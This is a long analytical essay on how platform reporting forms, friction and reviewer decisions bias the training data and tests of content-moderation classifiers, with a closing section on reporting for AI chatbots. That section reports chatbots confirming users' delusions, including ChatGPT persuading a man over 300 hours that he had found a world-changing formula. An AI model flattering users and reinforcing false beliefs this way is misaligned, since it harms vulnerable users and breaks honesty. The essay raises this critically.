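Coded abuse is a different problem, because a classifier can learn a code. Will told PEN America about a post that contained only a number, which people hostile to trans people use to refer to suicide rates. A moderator who doesn't know the reference wouldn't recognize the post as abuse. If the person reporting the post could explain it, the moderator could label it correctly and the classifier could learn from it. Several people PEN America interviewed said users sometimes don't report such posts because they can't add an explanation.

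Judging other cases requires facts about the people involved. One person in Lebanon reported pictures of two closeted men kissing, which someone had posted without their consent. The pictures put the men in danger because they were closeted in a country that criminalises homosexuality. A classifier that learned to detect pictures of men kissing would also remove those that couples were happy to share.

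Some distressing content should also stay up. A girl may be badly hurt by photographs of a party that all her classmates attended without her, but a company has no good reason to delete them, so "no violation" is the correct label. A classifier trained on such labels therefore doesn't measure how much people are suffering. Because someone like this girl may need help more than a removal, Béjar's team built reporting flows that offered help.

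### Why there are so few experiments

No experiment described so far randomly assigned reporting designs to people reporting severe abuse against themselves. In Ofcom's trial and the German simulation, participants reported content that nobody had aimed at them. Researchers can't ethically send people real threats or sexual blackmail to test whether they report it.

Surveys of victims avoid that problem but miss some of the people who matter most. Thorn used sensible protections when it surveyed children. It recruited them through their parents or caregivers, required the adult's consent, warned participants about the subject and put a link to support on every screen. Thorn acknowledges that children who have suffered severe harm, or who live in restrictive homes, may still be less likely to take part. For example, a parent who is abusing their child will probably not let the child take the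 survey.

Surveys also can't easily separate the effect of distress on reporting from the effect of the harm's severity. The most upset victims have often experienced the worst abuse, so they may report more than calmer victims because of what happened rather than how they feel.

A platform could run a safer experiment with people who have already chosen to report something. Everyone would get the existing form, and a random half would also see a support link or a box for explaining the context. The platform could then compare how many people in each group finish and how many of their reports reviewers confirm. Researchers would still need to protect participants' privacy and stop the trial early if the new version discouraged people from reporting. The results would not cover victims who were too frightened or ashamed to open the form.

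## Does friction keep out bad reports?

Companies have good reasons not to make reporting as easy as possible. Reviewing reports costs money, and many reports are mistaken or dishonest. Shim and Jhaver note that people flag posts to register a political objection, to pursue a personal vendetta, or as part of a group that wants something taken down. If a longer form mostly stopped these people, reviewers would find more real harm per hour, and classifiers would get more good examples for the same money.

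The evidence so far is mixed. Facebook, whose NetzDG form was hard to find, acted on a larger share of complaints than Twitter did. But in Ofcom's trial, adding the flag and the prompt didn't increase reports of neutral videos. The trial couldn't test how friction affects malicious reports, because participants had no enemies on the invented app.

### The theory of ordeals

Economists have a theory of when inconvenience is useful. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) asked how a government can direct benefits to the people who need them most when it can't observe need. One of their answers was an "ordeal", a burden that people must bear to qualify and that has no direct benefit to anyone. Eyal and Herlitz give waiting times, travel and form-filling in healthcare as examples.

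Suppose one person would gain 100 units of well-being from a benefit and another would gain only 10. If applying lowers each person's well-being by 11 units, the first will apply, for a net gain of 89, and the second won't. The burden of applying thus lets the government identify the needier person without investigating either of them.

The same reasoning applies to reports. A person sends one if

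value of the report to her > cost of reporting to her

A longer form makes reporting more burdensome. It removes bad reports and keeps good ones only if the burden is about equal for everyone and people with serious, accurate reports value them more than other people value theirs. Equal burdens are enough in the example because the two applicants' gains differ so much. Nichols and Zeckhauser's general conclusion is stricter. It requires restrictions to burden impostors substantially more than the intended recipients.

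The theory also fits reporting less well than welfare, because much of the benefit of a report goes to other people. Someone who has already spotted a scam may sensibly abandon a five-minute form for reporting it, even if her report would have protected hundreds of others.

### Who gives up when applying gets harder?

Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, tested the theory on American disability benefits, using 118 closings of Social Security field offices since 2000. These offices help people apply, but other officials make the medical decisions, so a closing made applying harder without changing who qualified. The government doesn't close offices at random, so Deshpande and Li compared areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later. Applications in the two groups had moved in parallel before the closings.

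After a closing, applications fell by 10% and the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%. An obstacle improves targeting only if successful applications fall by a smaller proportion than applications overall:

(1 + change in recipients) / (1 + change in applications) > 1

Here the ratio is 0.84 / 0.90, or about 0.93. About 55% of applications succeeded in the comparison areas, so a closing would lower the success rate to roughly 51%, making the pool of applicants slightly worse.

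The results by severity are more useful for thinking about training data:

| What happened to applications of this kind | Fall in applications after a closing |
|---|---|
| Never approved | 4.8% |
| Rejected at first, approved on appeal | 34% |
| Approved at first, improvement possible or expected | 17% |
| Approved at first, no improvement expected | 3.3% |

Nearly everyone with the most severe conditions kept applying, as the theory predicts, but so did people who would never qualify. Applications fell most among people whose cases were strong enough to win but not obvious enough to win immediately. If reporting forms work the same way, reviewers will still get reports of blatant abuse and reports that are plainly mistaken, but they will lose many of the borderline cases from which a classifier would learn the limits of what the rules allow.

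Applications also fell unevenly, by 14% among people who hadn't finished high school and by 5% among college graduates. Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the overall drop to congestion at the remaining offices, where the average walk-in wait rose by about five minutes and processing took over three days longer. They attribute only 4% to extra driving distance.

Closing an office is different from adding a screen to an app, and obstacles have worked better elsewhere. Deshpande and Li cite an experiment in Indonesia in which making households apply in person for a welfare programme, instead of enrolling them automatically, disproportionately screened out richer households. Making the journey longer reduced applications but didn't improve targeting further. In an American experiment, help with applying for food stamps brought in people who were healthier and qualified for smaller payments. So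 a small obstacle can sort people well, perhaps because some of those who don't qualify expect to be turned down. But someone who sincerely misunderstands a platform's rules doesn't expect their report to be rejected.

### Do people who try harder have better reports?

Complaints about the police resemble content reports more closely, because the person complaining receives no money. *Going the Extra Mile* (Ba, 2020) studies Chicago, where people could start a complaint by phone or online but had to visit a single office to sign a sworn statement. If they didn't, the investigation ended. The office moved about five miles in December 2011, which made the trip longer for some people and shorter for others.

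Distance discouraged people from signing complaints, but less so when the complaint was serious. An increase in distance of one standard deviation made people 6.2% less likely to sign a complaint about a violation of their rights, such as excessive force, and 16.3% less likely to sign one about police failing to help. Ba also simulated dropping the requirement and found that investigators would then uphold a smaller share of the serious complaints. Both results support friction, since they suggest that the trip screened out some weaker cases.

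Black complainants were willing to give up about twice as much time as others, but investigators upheld only 2.7% of their complaints about rights violations, compared with 11.1% for Hispanic and 30.4% for white complainants. Effort was therefore a poor sign of a valid complaint, unless the investigators were biased. In that case effort might have been a good sign, but nobody could have learned that from the recorded outcomes, and a classifier trained on them would have learned the investigators' bias. Chicago dropped the signature requirement in July 2021, according to the Chicago Police Department.

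Effort is probably a poor guide to accuracy online too, because friction selects for strong feelings, and people can feel strongly about acceptable content. Someone furious about a post that breaks no rule may fill in every box on the report form, while a bystander who notices an obvious scam may give up on the second screen.

### Organised groups can spread the cost

Meta defines mass reporting as coordinated abuse of its reporting systems to get accounts or content wrongly taken down. In 2021 the company removed a network in Vietnam that had falsely reported activists and other critics of the government. Its members mostly used real and duplicate accounts and filed hundreds, sometimes thousands, of complaints against their targets (Gleicher, 2021, in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report*).

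A Pakistani network that Facebook suspended in August 2020 had automated its reporting. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Reporting for Duty*, the network's members used a browser extension called Auto Reporter to report critics of Islam and of the Pakistani government, as well as members of the Ahmadi religious minority. They shared links that opened the reporting page for a particular account, and tutorials on creating fake accounts to report from. The network claimed more than 200 successes, but the researchers couldn't confirm that the reports had caused the removals, and some of the targeted accounts had clearly broken Facebook's rules.

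For a group like this, the average cost of a report is

(time to build the tool / number of reports) + time to send each one

Suppose someone spends ten hours building a tool and the group uses it to send 3,000 reports, which works out to 12 seconds of building time per report. If the platform then adds a screen, one person updates the tool, but every victim has to get through the new screen herself. She may also have to reread the abuse, which is no burden to the group. The added friction therefore burdens victims more than the group, the reverse of what Nichols and Zeckhauser's theory requires.

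Some people also have a financial reason to put up with a demanding form. Copyright complaints require more than ordinary reports do, yet scammers use them to get Instagram accounts suspended and then charge the owners to withdraw the complaint. Bradbury's *Copyright scammers get Instagram accounts suspended and demand payment* (2026) relays a BBC interview with an account holder who paid $50 in cryptocurrency and was immediately targeted again. SFLC.in's *False Copyright Strikes on Meta Platforms* (2026) reports that several Indian creators have described the same scheme. The motive can also be political. Repro Uncensored's *Coordinated Digital Attacks Target Activists Documenting Albania’s Flamingo Revolution* describes dozens of accounts that were restricted, mostly after copyright reports that looked coordinated. The campaign group says one person who filed such reports admitted being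 paid $1,800 to take down several accounts.

These cases show that friction doesn't stop people who are organised or well paid. A longer form may well put off a lot of casual troublemakers, but we can't tell from these cases how many.

The effect of false reports on the training data depends mainly on whether anyone checks them. If a reviewer correctly rejects a false report about an activist's post, the platform gains an accurate example of acceptable political speech. If the platform removes the post automatically and stores the removal as a label, the classifier learns to treat activism as a violation. Bradbury writes that Meta doesn't verify copyright complaints when people file them or check the filer's identity before acting. Checking identity there would improve the data more than making everyone answer another page of questions.

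### Judging reporters by their record

A platform can also put the burden on people who have misused reporting. It could give each account a score based on how many of its earlier reports reviewers confirmed, and use the score to order the queue. A new account has no record, so it should start near the average. If reviewers confirm 30% of all reports, one simple formula is

score = (confirmed reports + 3) / (all reports + 10)

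A newcomer scores 0.30, someone with 18 confirmed reports out of 20 scores 0.70, and someone with none confirmed out of 50 scores 0.05. Nobody has to fill in anything extra.

Scores can disadvantage victims, who may report only once or twice in their lives. A woman reporting her first threat would score 0.30 and wait behind a hobbyist with a score of 0.70. Yet the German study of verified reporters found that frequent reporters may be politically unrepresentative. The platform could avoid this by letting low scores move reports down the queue but not letting high scores move them up. Reviewers' mistakes also affect the scores. If reviewers keep missing coded abuse, the people who recognise it will look unreliable. The score should therefore affect only when someone reviews a report, not how they label it.

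Limits on repeated reports are simpler. Under Article 23 of the DSA, platforms must, after a warning, temporarily stop processing notices from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. This doesn't affect honest first-time reporters, but a group can get round any limit per account by using more accounts. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 accounts, most of them dormant, that an operation in Pakistan had mass-produced. Meta lists them under fraud and believes someone was probably storing them for later use, so they aren't evidence of mass reporting, but they show how easily accounts can be made in bulk. Platforms would do better to look for reports that arrive together from linked accounts and count them as one, because a reviewer learns little more from a thousand copies of a complaint than from the first.

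### Trusted flaggers

Under Article 22 of the DSA, platforms must prioritise reports from trusted flaggers, which national regulators accredit. An organisation has to show the regulator that it has expertise, is independent of the platforms, and reports accurately and objectively. The regulator can withdraw the status if the organisation's notices turn out to be inaccurate or poorly supported. These checks don't require ordinary users to do anything more when they report.

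Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, interviewed eight people from seven of the 46 trusted flaggers accredited when recruiting began. Getting accredited took one organisation six to seven months and more than 200 hours. The status brings no money. One participant described the work as "basically just an extra task", and another organisation gave it to whoever had time.

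Reporting was still laborious after accreditation, and every platform had its own procedure. One platform sent a link that expired after an hour and accepted at most 10 web addresses at a time. Meta had previously accepted reports by email, but its portal took only 20 addresses at a time, and a participant described splitting one report into as many as 60 separate reports. Another platform asked for a personal phone number to open an account. Some platforms asked for the same information again and then stopped replying. Seven organisations can't represent all trusted flaggers, many had only recently gained the status, and Sekwenz and colleagues didn't interview the platforms. But this friction is hard to defend as a way to keep out bad reports, because regulators have already vetted the people it slows down.

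Trusted flaggers' reports should make good training examples. At one organisation, two people check every item, and another reported a very high success rate, though it deals with intellectual property, where the law is often clearer. But these reports can only supplement those of ordinary users, because they cover a narrow selection of harms. Trusted flaggers report only illegal content, and only the kinds in their mandate, so they miss any harm that no organisation has the money to cover. They also can't see a threat in a private message unless the recipient brings it to them.

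### When friction helps the training set

Whether friction helps depends on how many reports the company can review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people send 1,000 reports a day: 200 about threats, 200 about quiet coercion and 600 that are mistaken. The company then introduces a longer form, and threat reports fall by 10%, while coercion reports and mistaken reports each fall by 60%.

| | Short form | Long form |
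|---|---|---|
| Reports sent | 1,000 | 500 |
| Share that are correct | 40% | 52% |
| Confirmed if reviewers check every report | 200 threats, 200 coercion | 180 threats, 80 coercion |
| Confirmed if reviewers check 400 at random | 80 threats, 80 coercion | 144 threats, 64 coercion |

If reviewers can check every report, the long form only shrinks the training set and skews it towards threats. If they can check just 400, the long form raises the number of confirmed examples from 160 to 208, but examples of coercion still fall from 80 to 64, so the larger training set would be worse for detecting coercion.

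So friction improves a training set when reviewers can't keep up and, for every kind of harm, the form removes a larger share of the mistaken reports than of the accurate ones. None of the studies here shows a reporting form that does this. A company that can't keep up can also rank its queue, as Facebook and LinkedIn have done, which at least keeps the unreviewed reports so that someone can sample them later. As companies use AI for more of the reviewing, a shortage of reviewers becomes a weaker reason to make reporting difficult.

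## What biases reach the training set?

Suppose a company trains a classifier to tell items with confirmed harm reports apart from everything else on its service. Most of the rest is harmless, but it also includes every harmful item that nobody reported or that reviewers failed to confirm. The company treats these items as harmless because it has no confirmed reports about them.

Let x be the content of an item, let y = 1 if the item is harmful, and let s = 1 if the company has recorded it as harmful. The labelling propensity is

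e(x) = P(s = 1 | y = 1, x)

This is the chance that someone reports a harmful item with this content and a reviewer confirms it. If reviewers never confirm a harmless item, then

P(s = 1 | x) = e(x) × P(y = 1 | x)

The company wants to know P(y = 1 | x), the probability that the message is harmful. The classifier learns P(s = 1 | x) instead, because the records contain only s. Its score is the true probability of harm multiplied by the propensity, so a low score can mean either that a message is probably harmless or that people rarely report messages like it.

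Reviewers sometimes confirm harmless items as harmful, for example after a mass-reporting campaign. This adds a second term to the formula, the probability that the item is harmless times the chance that reviewers wrongly confirm it. Leaving this term out simplifies the arithmetic and doesn't change the main result.

The propensity is the reporting rate times the confirmation rate, and crime statistics have the same two stages. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) gives the example of Kensington. Police there tended to reject complaints from white working-class residents, and people in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain at all, so too few crimes were recorded for both groups.

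### When missing reports do no damage

Machine-learning researchers call this problem positive-unlabelled learning. The company knows that some items are harmful (positive), and the unlabelled rest are a mix of harmful and harmless. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, compare it to medical records, which list diagnosed diseases. Many people with diabetes are undiagnosed, so a patient whose record doesn't mention diabetes may still have it.

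Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed that missing labels can be fairly harmless. They assumed that every positive item has the same chance c of getting a label, whatever its content. In that case

P(y = 1 | x) = P(s = 1 | x) / c

All the scores are too low by the same factor, c, so they still rank items in the right order. A company could find the worst 1,000 messages even if users reported only 2% of all abuse, provided that the 2% was random. It could also recover the true probabilities by estimating c. In an artificial example where 20% of the positives had labels, Elkan and Noto estimated c at 0.193 from just 20 labelled items.

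Real labels are rarely a random selection. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that a patient gets a diagnosis only if she visits a doctor, which depends on how severe her symptoms are and on her social and economic position. When propensities differ, the mix of harms in the training data changes too. In words, Bekker and Davis' formula for this is

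share of recorded harm = share of actual harm × (propensity of this kind / average propensity)

If people report obvious harm more often than subtle harm, the scores still rank messages in the right order. Suppose one group of messages is 90% likely to be harmful and has a propensity of 4%, while another is 60% likely and has a propensity of 1%. Their scores are 0.036 and 0.006. The order is right, but the first group scores six times as high as the second instead of one and a half times as high. Bekker and Davis prove that the order is always right when the propensity rises with how clearly positive an item is.

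The order can be wrong when reporting depends on other factors, such as whether a message is private, whether reporting it is embarrassing, or who sees it. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025) used mock online environments to test how much group loyalty influences which posts people flag, and concluded that this bias is common. Two equally abusive posts may therefore differ in how likely they are to be reported because different groups of people see them.

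### An example with insults and coercion

The following numbers are invented. A service has 10,000 insults and 10,000 coercive sexual messages, all of them harmful:

| | Insults | Coercive sexual messages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that people report | 4% | 0.5% |
| Share of those reports that reviewers confirm | 80% | 50% |
| Labelling propensity | 0.032 | 0.0025 |
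| Cases recorded as harmful | 320 | 25 |

Coercion is half of the actual harm but only 7% of the recorded harm, because an insult is 12.8 times as likely to be recorded. Most of that gap comes from reporting. Insults are 8 times as likely as coercion to be reported, and once reported, they are 1.6 times as likely to be confirmed.

Now suppose the classifier can recognise both types of message but can't tell which ones are harmful. Half of the 20,000 messages that look like insults are banter between friends, and half of the 20,000 that look coercive are part of a game between consenting adults. The classifier gives the apparent insults a score of 0.5 × 0.032 = 0.016 and the apparently coercive messages a score of 0.5 × 0.0025 = 0.00125.

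Any threshold between these two scores catches every insult and misses all the coercion. A company could easily end up with such a threshold by accident. If its reviewers can check 20,000 messages and it sends them the highest-scoring ones, they will see all the apparent insults and nothing else. Even a joke with a 4% chance of being a real insult would score slightly higher than a message with a 50% chance of being coercive.

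Changing the reporting flow can make this gap smaller or larger:

| Reporting flow | Share of insults reported | Share of coercion reported | Recorded as harmful | Coercion's share of the records | Ratio of propensities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4% | 0.5% | 320 insults, 25 coercion | 7% | 12.8 |
| Easier for both | 8% | 2% | 640 insults, 100 coercion | 14% | 6.4 |
| Easier for insults only | 12% | 0.5% | 960 insults, 25 coercion | 3% | 38.4 |

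The last flow produces the most reports and the largest training set, but also the most bias. A company could create it by adding a one-tap "insult" option below public comments without changing the form for private messages. The flow that makes both types easier to report quadruples the examples of coercion, but the propensity for insults is still more than six times that for coercion.

The damage depends on how the company uses the scores. If it trains a separate classifier for coercion and gives it its own threshold, the extra reports of insults do no harm. But the company still has only 25 examples of coercion to learn from, and those can be biased too. If victims report strangers more readily than former partners, the classifier will score former partners' messages too low.

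### Training only on reviewed items

A company can avoid treating unreported messages as harmless by training only on items that someone reviewed. In the example, reviewers confirmed 320 of 400 reported insults and 25 of 50 reported coercive messages. If nobody reported any harmless messages, the classifier would learn scores of 0.8 for insults and 0.5 for coercive messages. The reporting rate no longer affects the scores, and the ratio between them falls from 12.8 to 1.6. The remaining bias comes from reviewers' errors, which damage labels in a similar way to wrong categories.

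The classifier has learned only from messages that people chose to report, but the company will use it on all messages. This is called the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) explains it with bail decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant would fail to return to court only if the judge releases him, so the data contain no outcomes for defendants whom judges kept in jail. In the notation of *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018), a model trained on such data estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), where D = 1 means that a human decision revealed the outcome Y, but the user of the model wants P(Y | X).

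These two probabilities can be far apart. In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 messages saying "See you at the pool on Saturday" were threatening. If only frightened recipients report the message, and reviewers with enough context confirm those reports, every reviewed copy is labeled "threat". The classifier then gives the message a score near 1 and raises a false alarm on the 990 friendly copies. Training on everything would have given it a score below 0.01, and the service would have missed all 10 threats.

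Some harmful items may have no chance of getting a label. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the usual statistical corrections assume this never happens, and that the assumption is rarely reasonable under selective labels. For child sexual abuse, *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* predicts that reports will come only from children who are mature enough to see the point of reporting and are not under the offender's control. It also predicts that the usefulness of these reports will depend on how far the grooming has gone before the child realises what is happening. These are expert predictions rather than measurements.

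A classifier might still detect some of this abuse. If an offender sends the same messages to a child who reports them and a child who doesn't, the first child's report helps protect the second. The gap is worst for messages that offenders send only after they control a child, because similar messages may never be reported.

### How a small bias can grow

The bias can grow if the classifier influences what reviewers look at. Reviewers find more of whatever the classifier sends them, the company trains the next version on what they found, and the new version sends them more of the same.

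*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this process with a model of police patrols. An urn contains red and black balls, and each colour stands for one of two neighbourhoods. Each day the police draw a ball to decide where to send their only officer, then put it back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The paper proves that if the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one neighbourhood and 11% of visits to the other, the police will eventually send the officer only to the second. If the rates are equal, the long-run split depends on chance and on how many balls of each colour the urn started with.

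Suppose, as the model does, that reviewers split their attention according to what they have confirmed so far, starting from the 320 insults and 25 cases of coercion. If they confirm both kinds of harm at the same rate, coercion can be expected to stay at 7% of the records indefinitely, however much of it there really is. If they confirm insults even slightly more often, coercion's share shrinks towards zero.

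User reports weaken the feedback loop because they arrive no matter where reviewers are looking. In a case based on estimated drug use in Oakland, California, the correct share of patrols for one neighbourhood was 56.7%. When the model learned only from crimes that officers found, it ended up sending them there 100% of the time. When residents' reports have the same weight as those crimes, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives about 60%, much closer but still too high. The calculation assumes that residents report crime in proportion to how much there is. On a platform where people report 4% of insults and 0.5% of coercion, the reports sent to reviewers would over-represent insults relative to coercion.

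Facebook had the main parts of such a loop by 2020. Fortune (2020) reported that AI had begun ranking the review queue. According to VentureBeat, the queue combined items that users reported with items that the company's models found. Facebook also used a system called RIO to choose training examples for its hate speech classifiers. VentureBeat describes a component that estimated how valuable each post would be for training and picked the ones that would produce the most effective classifier.

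None of this shows that a runaway loop occurred. The urn model uses only past counts, whereas Facebook also ranked posts by severity, which could move a rare but serious harm up the queue. The company's random samples also brought in some content that no classifier had chosen. A system like RIO could reduce the bias by looking for examples of neglected harms. Whether it does depends on how the company measures whether a classifier is "effective", and that measurement can have the same bias.

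### Tests that hide the problem

A test built from confirmed reports has the same gaps as the reports, and the effect on the results can be large. Take a classifier that catches every insult and no coercion. It catches half of the harm. In a test set with the original mix of 320 insults and 25 cases of coercion, it catches 93%. The result changes with the reporting flow even though the classifier stays the same:

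| Reporting flow behind the test set | Share of harm caught in the test | Share of harm actually caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 50% |
| Easier for both | 86% | 50% |
| Easier for insults only | 97% | 50% |

The classifier gets its best test results when the test data comes from the most biased reporting flow, so a company that made coercion easier to report would see the results get worse and might conclude that the classifier had deteriorated. A new classifier that also caught all the coercion would double the amount of harm caught, but its score on the original test would rise by only seven percentage points.

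If the company treats unreported items as harmless, its tests will also count a classifier's correct detections of unreported harm as false alarms. In the example, half of the 20,000 apparent insults are harmful, so a classifier that flags all of them is right 50% of the time. Only 320 have a record of harm, so the test would score the classifier as right 1.6% of the time. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows that standard performance measures are biased on such data and how to correct them if the true share of positives is known.

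De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for hidden errors of this kind in data on 83,311 referrals to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, from 2010 to 2014. The county learns whether a child is later placed outside the home only if a call worker decides to investigate. The researchers made a partly artificial version of the data in which workers confidently and correctly screened out many calls. A model trained only on the investigated calls did badly on the screened-out ones, but this showed up only when the test included them. In the real data, adding such calls made no difference to overall performance, probably because workers had been highly confident about very few of them. Selective labels therefore don't always cause serious errors, but testing only on reviewed cases can't show whether they have.

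The same concern applies to content moderation. *Venire* (2024) describes a system that helps online communities decide which cases need a panel of moderators. It warns that selection effects in moderation logs could make the system's predictions worse, and that a test set drawn from those logs would not fully capture the problem. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the general problem that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process the system is supposed to improve.

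Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it compares its newer AI systems with its most experienced reviewers before using them. That guards against careless labels, but even excellent reviewers can't correct for items missing from the test, and Meta doesn't explain how it chooses the test items. Meta also cites an 80% fall in user reports of high-profile impersonation as a sign of success. It may well be one, since Meta describes no change to the reporting form, but reports would also fall if reporting became harder.

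### Facebook's friction in 2019

Facebook's public statistics show how friction can make a classifier look better. An October 2021 Wall Street Journal story based on internal documents, carried in Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, says that Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate speech complaints in 2019 and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. The Journal concluded that this had "inflated the apparent success of the technology" in the statistics. One of the changes added "friction" to the reporting process and sharply reduced complaints, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *New Internal Documents Contradict Facebook's Claims that AI Can Enforce Its Rules*. Facebook told the Journal that it had since removed some of this friction.

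Cost seems to have been a motive. Slashdot notes that, according to one document, Facebook spent $104 million a year reviewing suspected hate speech. In an internal report from August 2019, 74.9% of the cost of policing hate speech was attributed to reactive work, such as handling complaints and appeals (Thalen, in *Leaked docs show how Facebook tries to keep costs down*). The report listed ways to save money, including reviewing fewer user reports, ignoring complaints that seemed "benign" and adding friction to appeals. A Facebook spokesperson told Thalen that the document did not call for budget cuts, that the company had made none, and that its teams were spending more hours on hate speech every year. The company told the Journal that it had put the savings into improving its algorithms.

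The proactive rate, the share of removed posts that the platform found before users reported them, is the statistic most exposed to this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Facebook's technology finds 8,000 of the posts the company removes in a week and user reports lead to another 2,000. The proactive rate is 80%. If a longer reporting form halves the removals that start with a report, the rate rises to 8,000 / 9,000, or 89%, even though the technology finds no more posts than before and 1,000 more harmful posts stay up.

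But friction can't plausibly explain most of the rise in the share of hate speech removals that began with Facebook's technology, which went from 23.6% to about 95%. If the technology had found the same number of posts throughout, removals that began with a user report would have had to fall by about 98%, so the technology must have been finding far more than before. The documents support the narrower conclusion that friction exaggerated the improvement, but the published figures don't show by how much.

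In mid-2019, a senior engineer estimated that Facebook's detection technology removed posts responsible for just 2% of the views of hate speech. In March 2021, another team put the figure at 3% to 5%, Fox Business reports. Both estimates are compatible with a proactive rate above 90%, because that rate counts only the posts Facebook removed.

Rosen replied for Facebook that prevalence is the better measure because it counts the hate speech that people see. He wrote that prevalence had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to about 5 views in 10,000. He also argued that removals are only part of the work, since Facebook shows suspicious posts to fewer people when it isn't confident enough to delete them.

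Rosen is right about prevalence. It comes from a random sample, so making the report button harder to use can't directly improve it. But an overall prevalence figure can hide a bias between kinds of abuse. A sample of 100,000 views would contain only about 50 of hate speech, too few to divide reliably by target and language. Rosen's reply also doesn't address the training data. Fewer complaints probably meant fewer confirmed examples from users, but neither the company nor the published accounts of the documents reveal whether some kinds of hate speech lost more examples than others.

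### Has anyone measured this in a deployed classifier?

No study discussed here has traced a difference in reporting rates to the errors of a classifier in use on a platform. Facebook examined which kinds of hate speech its technology missed in an internal project called "worst of the worst". A company spokesman said the project helped to show what the technology "was and was not effectively detecting", according to a Washington Post story in the Press Herald. That suggests detection was uneven, but not that reporting was the cause, since some kinds of hate speech are harder to recognise.

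Meta says that one newer system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no existing review team had caught. Users may not have reported these scams, or reviewers may not have recognised them.

Experiments have examined parts of the process. *Like trainer, like bot?* (2017) built separate classifiers from the labels of different demographic groups to examine how each group's idea of what is offensive affects the classifier. This experiment concerns how people label items, not which items get labeled.

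The best evidence on unequal reporting comes from policing. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested whether training crime-prediction software on victims' reports rather than arrests prevents bias, as some vendors had suggested in defending their products. They simulated crime in Bogotá using a survey that asked about 10,000 residents whether they had been victims of a crime and whether they had told the police. They then trained a common type of prediction model only on the crimes that simulated victims reported. The predicted hot spots shifted from high-crime districts with little reporting towards districts where people reported more.

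The researchers generated the simulated crimes with a model similar to the one they tested, so its errors came mostly from gaps in reporting rather than from a poor choice of method. But under-reporting in some districts differs from under-reporting of some kinds of abusive message, because a text classifier can learn from one coercive message to recognise another. The crime model used only the time and place of past crimes, so it could not use the resemblance between reported and unreported robberies.

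Uneven records alone don't prove that people report unevenly. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) looks for areas whose reporting differs from that of similar areas, but warns that the difference is not an estimate of missing crime. Bekker and colleagues explain that missing labels can mean either that positives are rare or that positives are rarely labeled. The 25 recorded cases of coercion in the example could equally come from 10,000 actual cases with a propensity of 0.25% or from 50 with a propensity of 50%.

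## Do reports work differently for AI chatbots?

Usually only the user who asked for a chatbot's answer can report it, and that user may like the answer or not realise it is harmful. Reports are therefore a poorer guide to danger for chatbot companies than for a dating app that doesn't scan messages. But chatbot companies also depend less on reports, because they hold both sides of the conversation and can scan all of it.

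### One user and usually no bystanders

Someone who asks a chatbot for a starvation diet and gets one sees no reason to report it, like a teenager who searches for self-harm posts and finds them. Someone whose delusion the chatbot confirms may even think it is the best answer the chatbot has given.

The victim may also be outside the conversation. Google bans AI-generated sexual deepfakes and voice recordings made for scams from its app store. A woman whose face appears in a deepfake never saw the chat that produced it. She can report the picture wherever someone posts it, but she may not know which AI tool made it.

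One exception is shared chats. Anyone who opens a shared link can report the chat without signing in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*. Another is companion apps, where thousands of people may talk to the same character. 404 Media describes a complaint to American authorities about a "therapist" character on Character.AI that had exchanged 46 million messages. When a character has so many users, somebody will probably report it, even if nobody reports its worst conversations.

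Harm can also build up over many messages, whereas a thumbs-down is attached to one. In 2025 ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman, that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. The conversation lasted 300 hours and contained more than a million words, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025). A reviewer who read just one of those messages might see only enthusiasm.

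OpenAI tells users that its reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and at patterns over time. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), some risks become clear only across separate chats. For rare, serious cases, a model now writes short notes on earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations. In internal tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses across several chats improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The tests measured the chatbot's answers, not a safety classifier, and OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates.

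Ratings are less suited to harm spread over several chats. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company won't combine a user's feedback with their other conversations with Claude. That protects privacy, but it also means a rating can't reveal such harm.

### What the reporting controls offer

Reporting controls differ a lot, even within the same service. The table draws on instructions from OpenAI, Mistral AI and Google, including Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* and its separate page on Gemini in its office software.

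| Service | How to report | Examples of reasons offered |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT conversation | Thumbs-down, then "Select an issue", then further prompts | "Safety or Legal concern" |
| ChatGPT shared link | "Report content" | Harmful or offensive content, sexual abuse |
| Gemini | "More", then "Report legal issue" | A list of legal reasons |
| Gemini in office apps | "More", then "Report" | Spam, fraud, illegal content |
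| Mistral's Le Chat | A form that requires a link to the conversation | Harmful speech, violence, terrorism, non-consensual sexual imagery |

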